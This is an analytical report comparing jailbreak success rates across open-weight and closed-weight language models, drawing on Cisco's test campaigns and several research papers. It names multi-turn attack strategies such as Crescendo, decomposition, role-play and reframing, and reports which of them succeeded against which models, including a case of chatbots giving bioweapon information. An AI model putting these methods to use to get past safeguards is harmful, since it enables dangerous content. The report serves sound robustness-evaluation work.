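Two experiments tested whether jailbreaks lower the quality of a model's answers, separately from their effect on its willingness to respond. The first applied 37 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training. Because Dolphin complies even without a jailbreak, a change in its score should reflect a change in answer quality. The second applied the same methods to 171 harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the methods that were best at preventing refusals in ordinary models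 tended to lower the quality of the answers.

Jailbreaks can still be harmful. An attacker who picked the best of the tested methods for each request would have averaged at least 0.95 out of 1 on the rubric against each of the three safety-trained models in the study. The models date from 2024 or earlier and most of the methods were single prompts, so the experiments provide little evidence of how much answer quality drops when a newer model is jailbroken gradually over a conversation.

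Scoring answer quality also affects comparisons between models. A small open-weight model may comply with requests but lack the knowledge to answer them well, so it can score lower on a usefulness rubric than a more capable closed-weight model that complies less often. This is appropriate in a test of how much help an attacker could get, but misleading in a test of refusal training, because the low score partly reflects the small model's limited knowledge.

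### How the number of tries changes a gap

Suppose an attack has a chance q of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

For two models with q = 5% and q = 20%, the gap depends heavily on k:

| Tries | Model with q = 5% | Model with q = 20% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 20.0% | 15 points |
| 10 | 40.1% | 89.3% | 49 points |
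| 50 | 92.3% | 100.0% | 8 points |

Testers could report a modest gap, a large one or almost none between the same two models, depending on how many tries they allow. As the number of tries rises, the gap first grows because extra tries help the attacker more against the weaker model. It then shrinks because the weaker model has already failed on almost every goal.

The formula assumes that every goal is equally hard. Suppose that attacks on one model have a 10% chance of success on every goal, while attacks on another always succeed on 10% of the goals and never on the rest. Both models have an ASR of 10% with one try, but with ten tries the first model's ASR rises to 65% while the second's stays at 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when they made the replies of Llama 2 models more random. The average success rate per try stayed at about 20% except at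 the highest randomness settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose considerably.

Judge errors also add up over many tries. If a judge has an FPR of 10% and its errors are independent, ten harmless replies have a 65% chance of producing at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* shows how much this can matter for Best-of-N, an attack that draws up to 10,000 slightly varied replies for each goal. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful.

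Published comparisons often ignore differences in how success is counted. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text to add to a request. The study allowed its own method 392 replies per goal and GCG only one. They also found that plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, succeeded against Llama 2 on 83% of goals when they drew 50 replies per goal at a high randomness setting. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries, though with a different judge.

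Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, varied the judge and the budget separately for five multi-turn attacks. Besides Crescendo and X-Teaming, they tested Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and Foot-In-The-Door. In the generous setting, each attack kept its original configuration and could use up to 50 interactions with the target. In the limited setting, every attack had at most ten interactions and no restarts. They scored the replies either with the attack's own judge or with a jury of three judges that all had to agree. Their results give the following gaps between Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model, and the closed-weight GPT-5:

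| Attack | Generous budget, own judge | Generous budget, jury | Limited budget, own judge | Limited budget, jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 48 points | 46 points | 48 points | 45 points |
| X-Teaming | 33 points | 42 points | 37 points | 34 points |
| Chain of Attack | 16 points | 23 points | 38 points | 29 points |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 21 points | 11 points | 27 points | 21 points |
| ActorBreaker | 25 points | 11 points | 9 points | 7 points |

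Llama-3-70B was easier to attack than GPT-5 in every case, so the direction of the gap seems consistent for these two models. The gap ranges from 7 to 48 points. With Chain of Attack, the limited budget more than doubled the gap under the attack's own judge, because the success rate fell by 35 points on GPT-5 but only 13 on Llama-3-70B. With ActorBreaker, the limited budget cut the gap by almost two-thirds.

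The jury also changed the absolute rates substantially. With the generous budget, the success rate of Foot-In-The-Door on GPT-5 fell from 71% to 12%. Requiring unanimity removes false successes but also rejects real ones if even one judge misses them, so the true rate may lie in between.

### Whether conversation adds anything beyond extra tries

Researchers disagree about why multi-turn attacks succeed more often than single-turn ones. Multi-turn attacks may exploit a separate weakness, such as refusal training that contained mostly single requests, or they may just give the attacker more chances.

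Some of the evidence for a separate weakness doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Reddy and colleagues report a success rate of 86% with five turns and 35% with one, and they attribute the difference to gradually steering the model and wearing down its defenses. But five independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real retries would succeed somewhat less often, but extra chances could still account for much of the increase.

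In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) sent each attack both as a single message and divided over several messages with the same content, and labeled the replies by hand. Across eight models, the single-message version succeeded 21.0% of the time and the divided version 24.1%. This small difference suggests that dividing a request does little by itself to make an attack succeed.

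However, attacks often succeeded in one format but not the other. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only in the divided version and 8.3% only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, a third worked only as a single message and none only in the divided version. Gibbs and colleagues conclude that a model can be safe in one format and vulnerable in the other. That may be right, but the study had only 382 labeled tests across all eight models, so these percentages are probably based on a dozen or so successes per model. A model can also refuse a message once and comply when it is sent again, so some of the mismatch may be chance.

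Song and colleagues compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks with one try each and found that multi-turn attacks did better, and that their advantage grew with the number of turns. But a different model wrote the single-turn attacks, so the comparison also reflects how good the two attacking models were. The most striking result was in one category of harm, where the success rate was 44.8 points higher with six turns than with one. That category was among the five with the lowest single-turn rates, and categories chosen for low scores tend to score higher on any second measurement.

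The best-known study of multi-turn attacks by people is *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), which produced the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ) dataset. Experienced red-teamers attacked four defended versions of Llama-3-8B through a chat interface. Up to three people worked on each of 240 goals, and each person had at most 30 minutes per goal. An attack counted as successful only if it passed review by a human and then by a GPT-4o judge.

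On the three defenses that Li and colleagues could test against both human and automated attacks, people's success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. The study showed that a defense that did well against the automated attacks of the time would not necessarily hold up against people. It doesn't show how much the additional turns contributed, because the automated attacks were all single-turn and the attacker and the amount of effort differed too. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the rates.

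Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence that conversation matters, because they held the budget and the judges fixed. They replaced Crescendo's message-writing component with the equivalent component from each of the other attacks, and the success rate fell substantially. The two strongest attacks under the limited budget, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message after reading the target's replies, while the other three plan their messages in advance. Reading the replies therefore seems to help even when the number of interactions is the same. But an attacker can also read a reply and then start a new chat, as PAIR does. To measure what the conversation itself adds, a tester would have to compare the same attacker, given the same number of replies, in a single conversation and in a series of new chats.

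## Two company test campaigns, one on each kind of model

Cisco, the American networking company, ran two widely reported sets of multi-turn tests, publishing results for eight open-weight models in November 2025 and for 15 closed-weight models in May 2026. On average, multi-turn attacks succeeded much more often against the open-weight models. The studies differ in too many ways to treat the difference between their averages as the robustness gap.

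Cisco also sells AI security products. The November tests ran on AI Validation, which Cisco describes as part of its commercial package, AI Defense. When Cisco announced the May results, it argued that if no model can withstand repeated attacks, protection has to come from outside the model, and it pointed readers to AI Defense. Cisco therefore has a commercial reason to publish high attack success rates, but no obvious reason to favor either open-weight or closed-weight models.

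### Eight open-weight models

Chang, Conley and colleagues tested one model from each of eight developers in *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025). For the single-turn test, they sent each model 1,024 prompts drawn at random from Cisco's private database and balanced across threat types and attack techniques.

In the multi-turn test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the attacks and also judged whether they had worked. The test used 96 harmful goals with five strategies for each, and conversations averaged five to ten turns. A target model failed if it produced harmful content, revealed private information such as its hidden instructions, or otherwise bypassed its restrictions. It passed if it refused or turned the request into something harmless.

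| Open-weight model | Developer | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
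| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |
| Average | | 13.1% | 64.2% | |

Chang and colleagues say that multi-turn attacks were 2 to 10 times as successful as single-turn ones, but the ratios in their results run from about 1.7 to 8.5. These ratios are also a poor guide to which models are weakest. Phi-4 has the highest ratio mainly because so few single prompts worked on it. Mistral Large 2 had the highest attack success rate in both tests, yet its ratio is the second-lowest.

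Press coverage made the contrast look even larger. According to a VentureBeat headline, models block 87% of single attacks but just 8% when attackers persist. The 87% is an average over all eight models, but the 8% is for Mistral Large 2 alone. On average, the eight models blocked about 36% of multi-turn attacks.

Unusually, Gemma 3 1B had a fairly high single-turn ASR but the lowest multi-turn ASR. Chang and colleagues suggest that this reflects Google's emphasis on safety, as part of a broader explanation based on developers' priorities. But Gemma is also by far the smallest model in the group, at about a billion parameters, and may lose track of a long conversation or write answers too poor for the judge to count as harmful. The study didn't test a larger Gemma model, and Chang and colleagues list testing different sizes of model from one family as future work.

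The choice of strategy made much less difference than the choice of model. Besides Crescendo, the attacker used decomposition, which splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. In role-play, the attacker asks the model to adopt a persona. Misdirection relies on ambiguous context, and reframing presents a refused request in a different light. The rates for each were:

| Model | Misdirection | Crescendo | Decomposition | Role-play | Reframing |
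|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 94.78% | 92.69% | 95.00% | 92.44% | 89.15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.27% | 85.28% | 91.33% | 87.37% | 81.82% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.23% | 89.33% | 86.69% | 84.29% | 81.75% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 86.91% | 80.19% | 79.66% | 71.48% | 82.37% |
| Phi-4 | 49.13% | 49.21% | 55.63% | 55.52% | 60.71% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 48.19% | 50.32% | 47.59% | 46.34% | 49.26% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37.74% | 38.31% | 41.58% | 36.40% | 43.26% |
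| Gemma 3 1B | 30.55% | 23.90% | 25.51% | 19.80% | 32.56% |
| Average | 65.7% | 63.7% | 65.4% | 61.7% | 65.1% |

The averages for the five strategies are within about four points of each other, but for any one strategy, the strongest and weakest models are 57 to 73 points apart. Reframing was the least effective strategy on the three weakest models. It was the most effective on three of the four strongest and a close second on the other, GLM-4.5-Air, possibly because models that refuse more often give the attacker more refusals to work with.

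### Fifteen closed-weight models

For *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed-weight models. They also analyzed 6,986 multi-turn attacks from 1,456 conversations, an average of about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. Cisco says that all 15 faced the same prompts in the same harness. Two of the 15 are the same model, Grok 4.1 Fast, with its reasoning mode on and off.

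| Closed-weight model | Developer | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | xAI | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | xAI | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | Amazon | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | Amazon | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 4.74% | 23.50% |
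| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 3.6% | 16.20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.2–3.6% | 13.53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 2.2–3.6% | 13.36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | about 2.6% | 12.97% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | OpenAI | about 9.6% | 12.61% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | about 9.6% | 12.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Average | | about 18.6% | 27.5% |

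The single-turn figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is from SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026). The figures marked "about" are calculated from scores on Cisco's public leaderboard, as listed in March 2026 in Shvartsman's *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard*. A model's score is the average of the percentage of single-turn attacks it resists and the percentage of multi-turn attacks it resists. For example, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 89.1 and resisted 87.8% of multi-turn attacks, so it must have resisted about 90.4% of single-turn attacks. For two of the Claude models, the table shows the range that Conley and Chang give for the whole Claude family.

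All three Nova models had a much lower ASR in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn one. Extra turns shouldn't make an attacker less successful, because it can always begin with the best available single prompt. The two tests must therefore differ in some way other than length, such as their goals or how well the attacks were written, so the increases for the other models don't measure the effect of conversation alone.

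The results do support Conley and Chang's narrower conclusion that a good single-turn score doesn't guarantee a good multi-turn one. GPT-5.4 had a lower single-turn ASR than GPT-5.4 Mini but about twice the multi-turn ASR.

The strategies again mattered less than the models. Across all 15 models, Crescendo had the lowest success rate, at 20.04%, and role-play the highest, at 29.89%. For each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models differed by 79.5 to 89.3 points. Role-play had been the least successful strategy on the open-weight models, so the apparent difference between the two groups depends on the strategy, at about 32 points for role-play and 44 for Crescendo.

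The overall rates also combine harms of very different severity. The single-turn prompts include requests for profanity and specialized advice as well as hate speech. In the multi-turn test, 46 of 75 attacks about murder succeeded, compared with 31 of 75 attempts to extract hidden instructions and only 2 of 54 attacks about bomb threats. Each model faced only about five attacks per category, too few to show which models are weak on which subjects.

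### The two groups side by side

| | Open-weight (November 2025) | Closed-weight (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 8 | 15 |
| Developers | 8 | 5 |
| Multi-turn ASR, range | 25.86–92.78% | 7.89–88.30% |
| Multi-turn ASR, average | 64.2% | 27.5% |
| Multi-turn ASR, median | 66.9% | 16.2% |
| Single-turn ASR, range | 6.35–21.97% | 2.19–64.91% |
| Single-turn ASR, average | 13.1% | about 18.6% |
| Single-turn ASR, median | 14.0% | about 9.6% |

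The average multi-turn ASR was 36.7 points higher for the open-weight group. A few closed-weight models with high ASRs make the two groups' ranges overlap almost entirely, which obscures this difference. Ten of the 15 closed-weight models had a lower ASR than Gemma 3 1B, the most resistant open-weight model. The open-weight model had the higher ASR in 105 of the 120 possible pairings of an open-weight model with a closed-weight one.

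The difference depends heavily on which developers are in the sample, though. Anthropic and OpenAI account for nine of the 15 closed-weight results. Weighting the five closed-weight developers equally raises the group's average to 38.7% and reduces the difference to 25.5 points. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning did worse than seven of the eight open-weight models, and Gemini 3 Pro did worse than four of them, so keeping the weights private doesn't make a model robust.

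In the single-turn tests, the order of the averages reverses, with the closed-weight models doing worse. The reversal is entirely due to Amazon's three Nova models. Without them, the closed-weight average falls to just under 10%, below the open-weight average of 13.1%. Even with Nova included, the closed-weight group has the lower median.

### Why the difference isn't a measurement of the gap

The two campaigns used different prompts. For the November single-turn test, Chang and colleagues sampled at random from Cisco's database. Conley and Chang say the May prompts came from banks that Cisco's researchers had built partly from prompts with high success rates, and they warn that the results reflect this selection. The closed-weight models may therefore have faced single prompts that were harder to resist, which would make them look worse than the November set would have. It isn't clear how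 the multi-turn goals compare.

Most of the closed-weight models were also newer. They came out between September 2025 and March 2026, when developers had had more time to train against multi-turn attacks, while the open-weight ones came out between July 2024 and August 2025. Some of the robustness gap may therefore come from progress over time that open-weight developers have made too. The open-weight models also range in size from one billion parameters (Gemma) to several hundred billion (DeepSeek V3.1), and the closed-weight developers don't publish their models' sizes.

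The two reports describe the unit of success differently. The November report counts an attack as successful if the attacker achieved its goal in the conversation. The May study counts individual attacks, with an average of 4.8 per conversation. If those attacks are separate tries at one goal, counting a conversation as a success whenever any of them works would raise the closed-weight rates considerably. If the tries were also independent, the closed-weight average would rise from 27.5% to about 65%, which would eliminate the difference between the groups.

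Judging by the counts, the problem is probably less serious than this. The May study has 97 conversations per model, close to November's 96 goals, and 4.8 attacks per conversation, close to the five strategies. A "conversation" in the May data may therefore cover everything the attacker tried for one goal, and an "attack" may be what the November report calls a conversation.

The November count is ambiguous too. Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations "across all models", but 499 may be the number for each model. Dividing 499 among the models would give about 62 each, and Mistral's 92.78% can't come from 62 conversations, because 57 successes would be 91.9% and 58 would be 93.5%. Trying five strategies for each of 96 goals would also take 480 conversations, which is close to 499.

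The two campaigns may also have used different judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the November attacks. Conley and Chang used the success labels already in Cisco's data without judging the replies again. They leave out of scope how often those labels are wrong and what mix of automated and human review produced them.

Judges can differ enough to affect this comparison. If 30% of attacks really succeeded, the error rates that Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues measured in JailbreakBench would result in an ASR of 45% with the HarmBench classifier and 18% with the first version of Llama Guard. This 27-point difference on the same replies is almost three-quarters of the difference between Cisco's two groups. There is no evidence that Cisco's judges differed this much, but the reports don't rule it out.

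The May report also doesn't name the model that wrote its attacks. If that model was stronger than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the closed-weight models faced a harder test, and the real gap could be larger than 36.7 points.

Cisco could settle these questions by running both groups of models through one harness on the same date and publishing the judge's error rates for each model. Failing that, it could retest two or three of the November models with the May prompts and attacker to see how much the test had changed.

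### How precise the individual scores are

Conley and Chang report a margin of error for each model, using the standard formula for a proportion:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the ASR and n is the number of attacks. GPT-5.4 had an ASR of 24.68% in about 466 attacks, so the margin is:

1.96 × √(0.2468 × 0.7532 / 466) = 3.9 percentage points

This assumes the attacks are independent, but those within one conversation probably aren't. If one strategy gets a model to help with a goal, another strategy is more likely to work for that goal too. In the extreme case where all the attacks in a conversation succeed or fail together, GPT-5.4's result would contain only about 97 independent observations, and the margin would rise to 8.6 points.

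The true margin is probably in between. Statisticians estimate it by multiplying the simple margin by √(1 + (m − 1) × r), where m is the number of attacks per conversation and r is the correlation between their results. With m = 4.8 and r = 0.5, the margin is 6.7 points.

GPT-5.4's ASR is 8.5 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's. If all the attacks are independent, the margin of error on that difference is 5.1 points, so the gap is probably real. In the extreme case, the margin is 11.3 points, and the order could be due to chance. Some of the error would cancel out in a direct comparison because both models faced the same prompts, but calculating how much requires the result of each attack. The seven models with ASRs between 11% and 17% are too close to rank with any confidence.

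The 36.7-point difference between the group averages is much too large to come from this kind of error. The doubts about it concern the test design and the choice of models, and more attacks of the same kind wouldn't resolve them.

### Cisco's leaderboard and later announcements

In March 2026, Cisco launched a public ranking of open-weight and closed-weight models. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explain that half of each model's score comes from single-turn tests and half from multi-turn tests. Cisco adds no filters of its own, but some cloud providers have filters that customers can't switch off, so a score may partly reflect those filters.

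At launch, Anthropic had eight of the top ten places and OpenAI had the other two (Ortiz, 2026, *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs*). Mistral's open-weight Magistral Small and Ministral 3 14B took the last two places, and the bottom ten also included models from DeepSeek, Cohere, Qwen and xAI. A single ranking avoids some of the problems of comparing two reports, and the pattern here is broadly similar, with closed-weight models at the top and a mixture of open- and closed-weight models near the bottom.

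The combined score can hide the multi-turn result. At the rates in the May report, GPT-5.4 would score 86.3 and Nova 2 Lite 79.0, even though multi-turn attacks succeeded three times as often on GPT-5.4. The multi-turn half of the score, viewed separately, is a better guide to how models hold up in conversation. By July 2026 the leaderboard covered 105 models, according to *Multi-turn attacks broke AI models 88% of the time* (2026), an account of a conference panel on which Chang spoke.

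Also in July, Cisco researchers got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information about biological weapons within five turns, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), which is based on a Wall Street Journal story. The headline's claim that attack success rates "hit 88%" probably refers to the 88.30% from the May study, which was for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning and covered all kinds of harm. It shouldn't be read as the success rate of biological-weapons requests on the three chatbots. The July result shows that safeguards on leading closed-weight products can fail on one of the subjects their developers guard most closely, but it gives little indication of how often.

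Cisco's attacker is also changing. In November, Chang and Varakantam (2026) announced in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos would help plan and write attacks in the version of the product that adapts to each customer's system. This gives Cisco a commercial tie to the company at the top of its leaderboard, although the announcement came more than seven months after the launch ranking.

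Claude Mythos is far more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three attacker models that Chao, Robey and colleagues compared in 2023. If Cisco starts using Mythos for published tests as well, success rates could rise sharply even on models that haven't changed. Cisco would then have to retest the older models before anyone could compare them with newer ones.

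## Research papers that run one attack on many models

Some research papers test every model in the same harness, which is the fixed set of goals, attacker, judge, budget and settings. This avoids the main problem in comparing Cisco's two campaigns, because a difference between open-weight and closed-weight models can't come from a change of prompts or a new attacker model.

*EasyJailbreak* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) ran 11 attack methods on ten models and used GPT-4 Turbo to judge the replies. The two closed-weight models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 45%, and the eight open-weight models averaged 66%. The groups overlapped even then, with Meta's two open-weight Llama 2 models (31% and 37%) about as resistant as GPT-4 (33%). Developers have since replaced all ten models, so these figures are only of historical interest.

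Four more recent papers use adaptive attacks on newer models. Young repeated the Tempest tree search on ten models in December 2025. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, built a toolkit of 37 attack methods and tried most of them on 20 models. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, let four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, plan and hold the conversations themselves. Shen and colleagues ran their five-phase attack, AMT-X, on six models. The four harnesses were:

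| Study | Closed-weight targets | Open-weight targets | Attacker | Judge | Goals | Budget per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0 | 10 | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek V3.1 | 100 | Up to six branches of up to five turns |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 | 12 | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini | 200 | Depends on the attack method |
| Hagendorff and colleagues | 5 | 4 | DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini, Qwen3 235B | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 | 70 | One ten-turn conversation per attacker |
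| Shen and colleagues | 4 | 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 3 12B, Llama 4 Maverick, gpt-oss-20b | 7 | 12 planned turns, 15 at most |

The figure of 200 goals for Wang and colleagues is inferred from their success rates, which are all multiples of half a percent.

### Ten open-weight models under one tree search

All ten models Young tested had published weights. Young describes them as frontier models from eight vendors, but labels only one, Google's Gemma 3 12B, "open-weight". Most of the others are labeled "cloud" because Young accessed them through a cloud service. The study therefore shows how widely open-weight models differ, but does not directly measure the gap between them and closed-weight models. Young cites the original Tempest result of 97% on GPT-4, but that test used a different attacker model.

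| Open-weight model | Developer | ASR | Messages sent to the model per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 100% | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Google | 100% | 3.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | Zhipu AI | 99% | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 99% | 7.2 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 97% | 12.7 |
| Cogito 2.1 | Deep Cogito | 96% | 33.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 78% | 80.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 73% | 79.7 |
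| MiniMax M2 | MiniMax | 55% | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 42% | 28.0 |

The attack's success rates on six models are too close to 100% to rank them, but the number of messages it needed separates them better. Cogito 2.1 took about 33 messages per goal, while the first message usually succeeded against Mistral Large 3, so that model's test was hardly multi-turn.

The last column shows that MiniMax M2 and Kimi K2 Thinking, the two most resistant models, received far fewer messages than the gpt-oss models. This is unexpected, because a search that fails should use up its budget and therefore send more messages. Perhaps the program pruned their branches early because none of the replies scored well. Whatever the reason, a longer search might have succeeded more often against these two models.

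DeepSeek V3.1 was the attacker, the judge and one of the targets in this study. As a check, Young had Llama Guard 3 judge a sample of 500 conversations, and the two judges agreed on 78.8%. Only DeepSeek labeled the reply harmful in 74 of the disagreements, and only Llama Guard did in the other 32, so the published rates may be somewhat high. This error could matter more for the middle of the ranking than for Mistral Large 3, which would remain very weak under either judge.

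In Cisco's first campaign, Gemma 3 1B was unexpectedly the most resistant of eight open-weight models to multi-turn attacks. In these tests, the larger Gemma 3 12B failed to resist the attack on any goal. The harnesses differ, but this result makes it less likely that Google had trained the Gemma 3 family to be unusually robust, and more likely that the 1B model was too weak to write a convincing harmful answer.

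Success also depended on the goal. The attacker succeeded against all ten models on 19 of the 100 goals, and failed against at least half of the models on only three. Against MiniMax M2, it succeeded on 10% of the goals about violence and 70% of those about privacy. A different mix of goals could change MiniMax M2's score substantially while leaving Mistral Large 3's at or near 100%.

### Averages for the two groups

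Wang and colleagues tested the largest mixed group of models. Ten of their targets accept images and faced 35 attacks, including nine that use pictures. The other ten faced only the 26 text attacks. Averages over different sets of attacks aren't comparable, so the following figures are recalculated from the 26 attacks that all 20 models faced:

| Model | Weights | Average ASR, 26 attacks | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
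|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | closed | 11.4% | 9.0% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | closed | 25.7% | 32.5% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | closed | 34.2% | 47.0% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | closed | 37.4% | 51.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | closed | 37.6% | 12.0% | 94.0% |
| MiniMax-M2 | open | 39.0% | 50.5% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | open | 41.9% | 21.5% | 80.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | closed | 42.8% | 41.0% | 90.5% |
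| Hunyuan-A13B | open | 43.4% | 47.5% | 97.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | open | 47.4% | 17.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | open | 49.2% | 49.0% | 98.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | open | 52.4% | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | closed | 55.6% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | open | 60.4% | 30.5% | 98.0% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | open | 62.5% | 46.5% | 95.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | open | 66.1% | 61.0% | 91.0% |
| Kimi K2 | open | 66.2% | 57.5% | 89.5% |
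| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 67.8% | 48.0% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | open | 72.1% | 56.0% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | open | 72.5% | 59.0% | 99.0% |

The closed-weight models have an average ASR of 39.1% and the open-weight models 56.1%, a gap of 17 percentage points. Five of the eight closed-weight models have a lower average than any open-weight model. The other three overlap with the open-weight group, and only the two DeepSeek models have a higher average than Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 78 of the 96 possible pairs of one open-weight and one closed-weight model, the open-weight model has the higher ASR.

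Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that proprietary and open-source models are about equally susceptible. They point out that only Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 averaged below 30%. But that threshold groups Gemini 3 Pro, which averaged about 34%, with DeepSeek V3.2, whose average was more than twice as high.

The paper's introduction uses its most quoted figure, 49.14%, as an overall average. The figure is easy to misread as a maximum because the abstract gives leading models' average success rates as "as high as 49.14%". The paper's averages for individual models range from 13.44% to 72.46%.

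Unlike Cisco's gap, this one doesn't shrink considerably when each developer counts equally within its group. The closed-weight average is then 38% and the open-weight average 56%. But the gap depends partly on OpenAI and Anthropic. Without their three models, the closed-weight average rises to 48% and the gap falls by half, to about 8 points.

Hagendorff and colleagues used a simpler attack. Each attacker model received a goal and a page of general instructions, including some suggested tactics, and then had ten turns to talk the target into helping. The program didn't delete refusals or branch the conversation. The judges rated each reply from 0 to 5, and a goal counted as a success only if a reply got the top score, which the researchers reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. A target's rate is the share of the 70 goals on which it gave such a reply to any of the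 four attackers:

| Target | Weights | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | closed | 2.86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | open | 32.86% |
| o4-mini | closed | 34.29% |
| GPT-4o | closed | 61.43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | open | 71.43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | open | 90.00% |

The four closed-weight models average 42.5% and the three open-weight ones 64.8%. The study also included the closed-weight Grok 3 and the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick. The article's discussion of the most and least resistant models implies that both models fall between o4-mini and the pair at 71.43%. If so, the gap between the full groups is between 9 and 26 points. Llama 3.1 70B again shows the overlap between the groups, since it was slightly more resistant than o4-mini and much more resistant than GPT-4o.

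The "overall jailbreak success rate" of 97.14% in the abstract is the share of goals (68 of 70) that succeeded at least once across 36 pairings of an attacker with a target. Each goal had 360 replies in which to succeed. The seven published success rates for individual targets average 52%.

With only seven goals, AMT-X gives much weaker evidence about individual models. Shen and colleagues count successes in two ways. The lenient count includes any reply that passes at least one of three key tests: whether the harmful answer is complete, whether it contains real values instead of placeholders, and whether someone could follow its instructions. The strict count requires all three. They ran the whole experiment three times, with strict rates of 66.7%, 69.0% and 78.6%, and published results by model for the highest-scoring run:

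| Target | Weights | Lenient successes | Strict successes | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 3.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | open | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | open | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | closed | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | closed | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 4.7 |
| Grok 4 | closed | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3.1 |

The lenient count barely distinguishes the models, because by that count the attack failed only once, against GPT-5.2 on a goal about biological weapons. By the strict count, it succeeded in 20 of 28 attempts against the closed-weight models (71%) and 13 of 14 against the open-weight models (93%).

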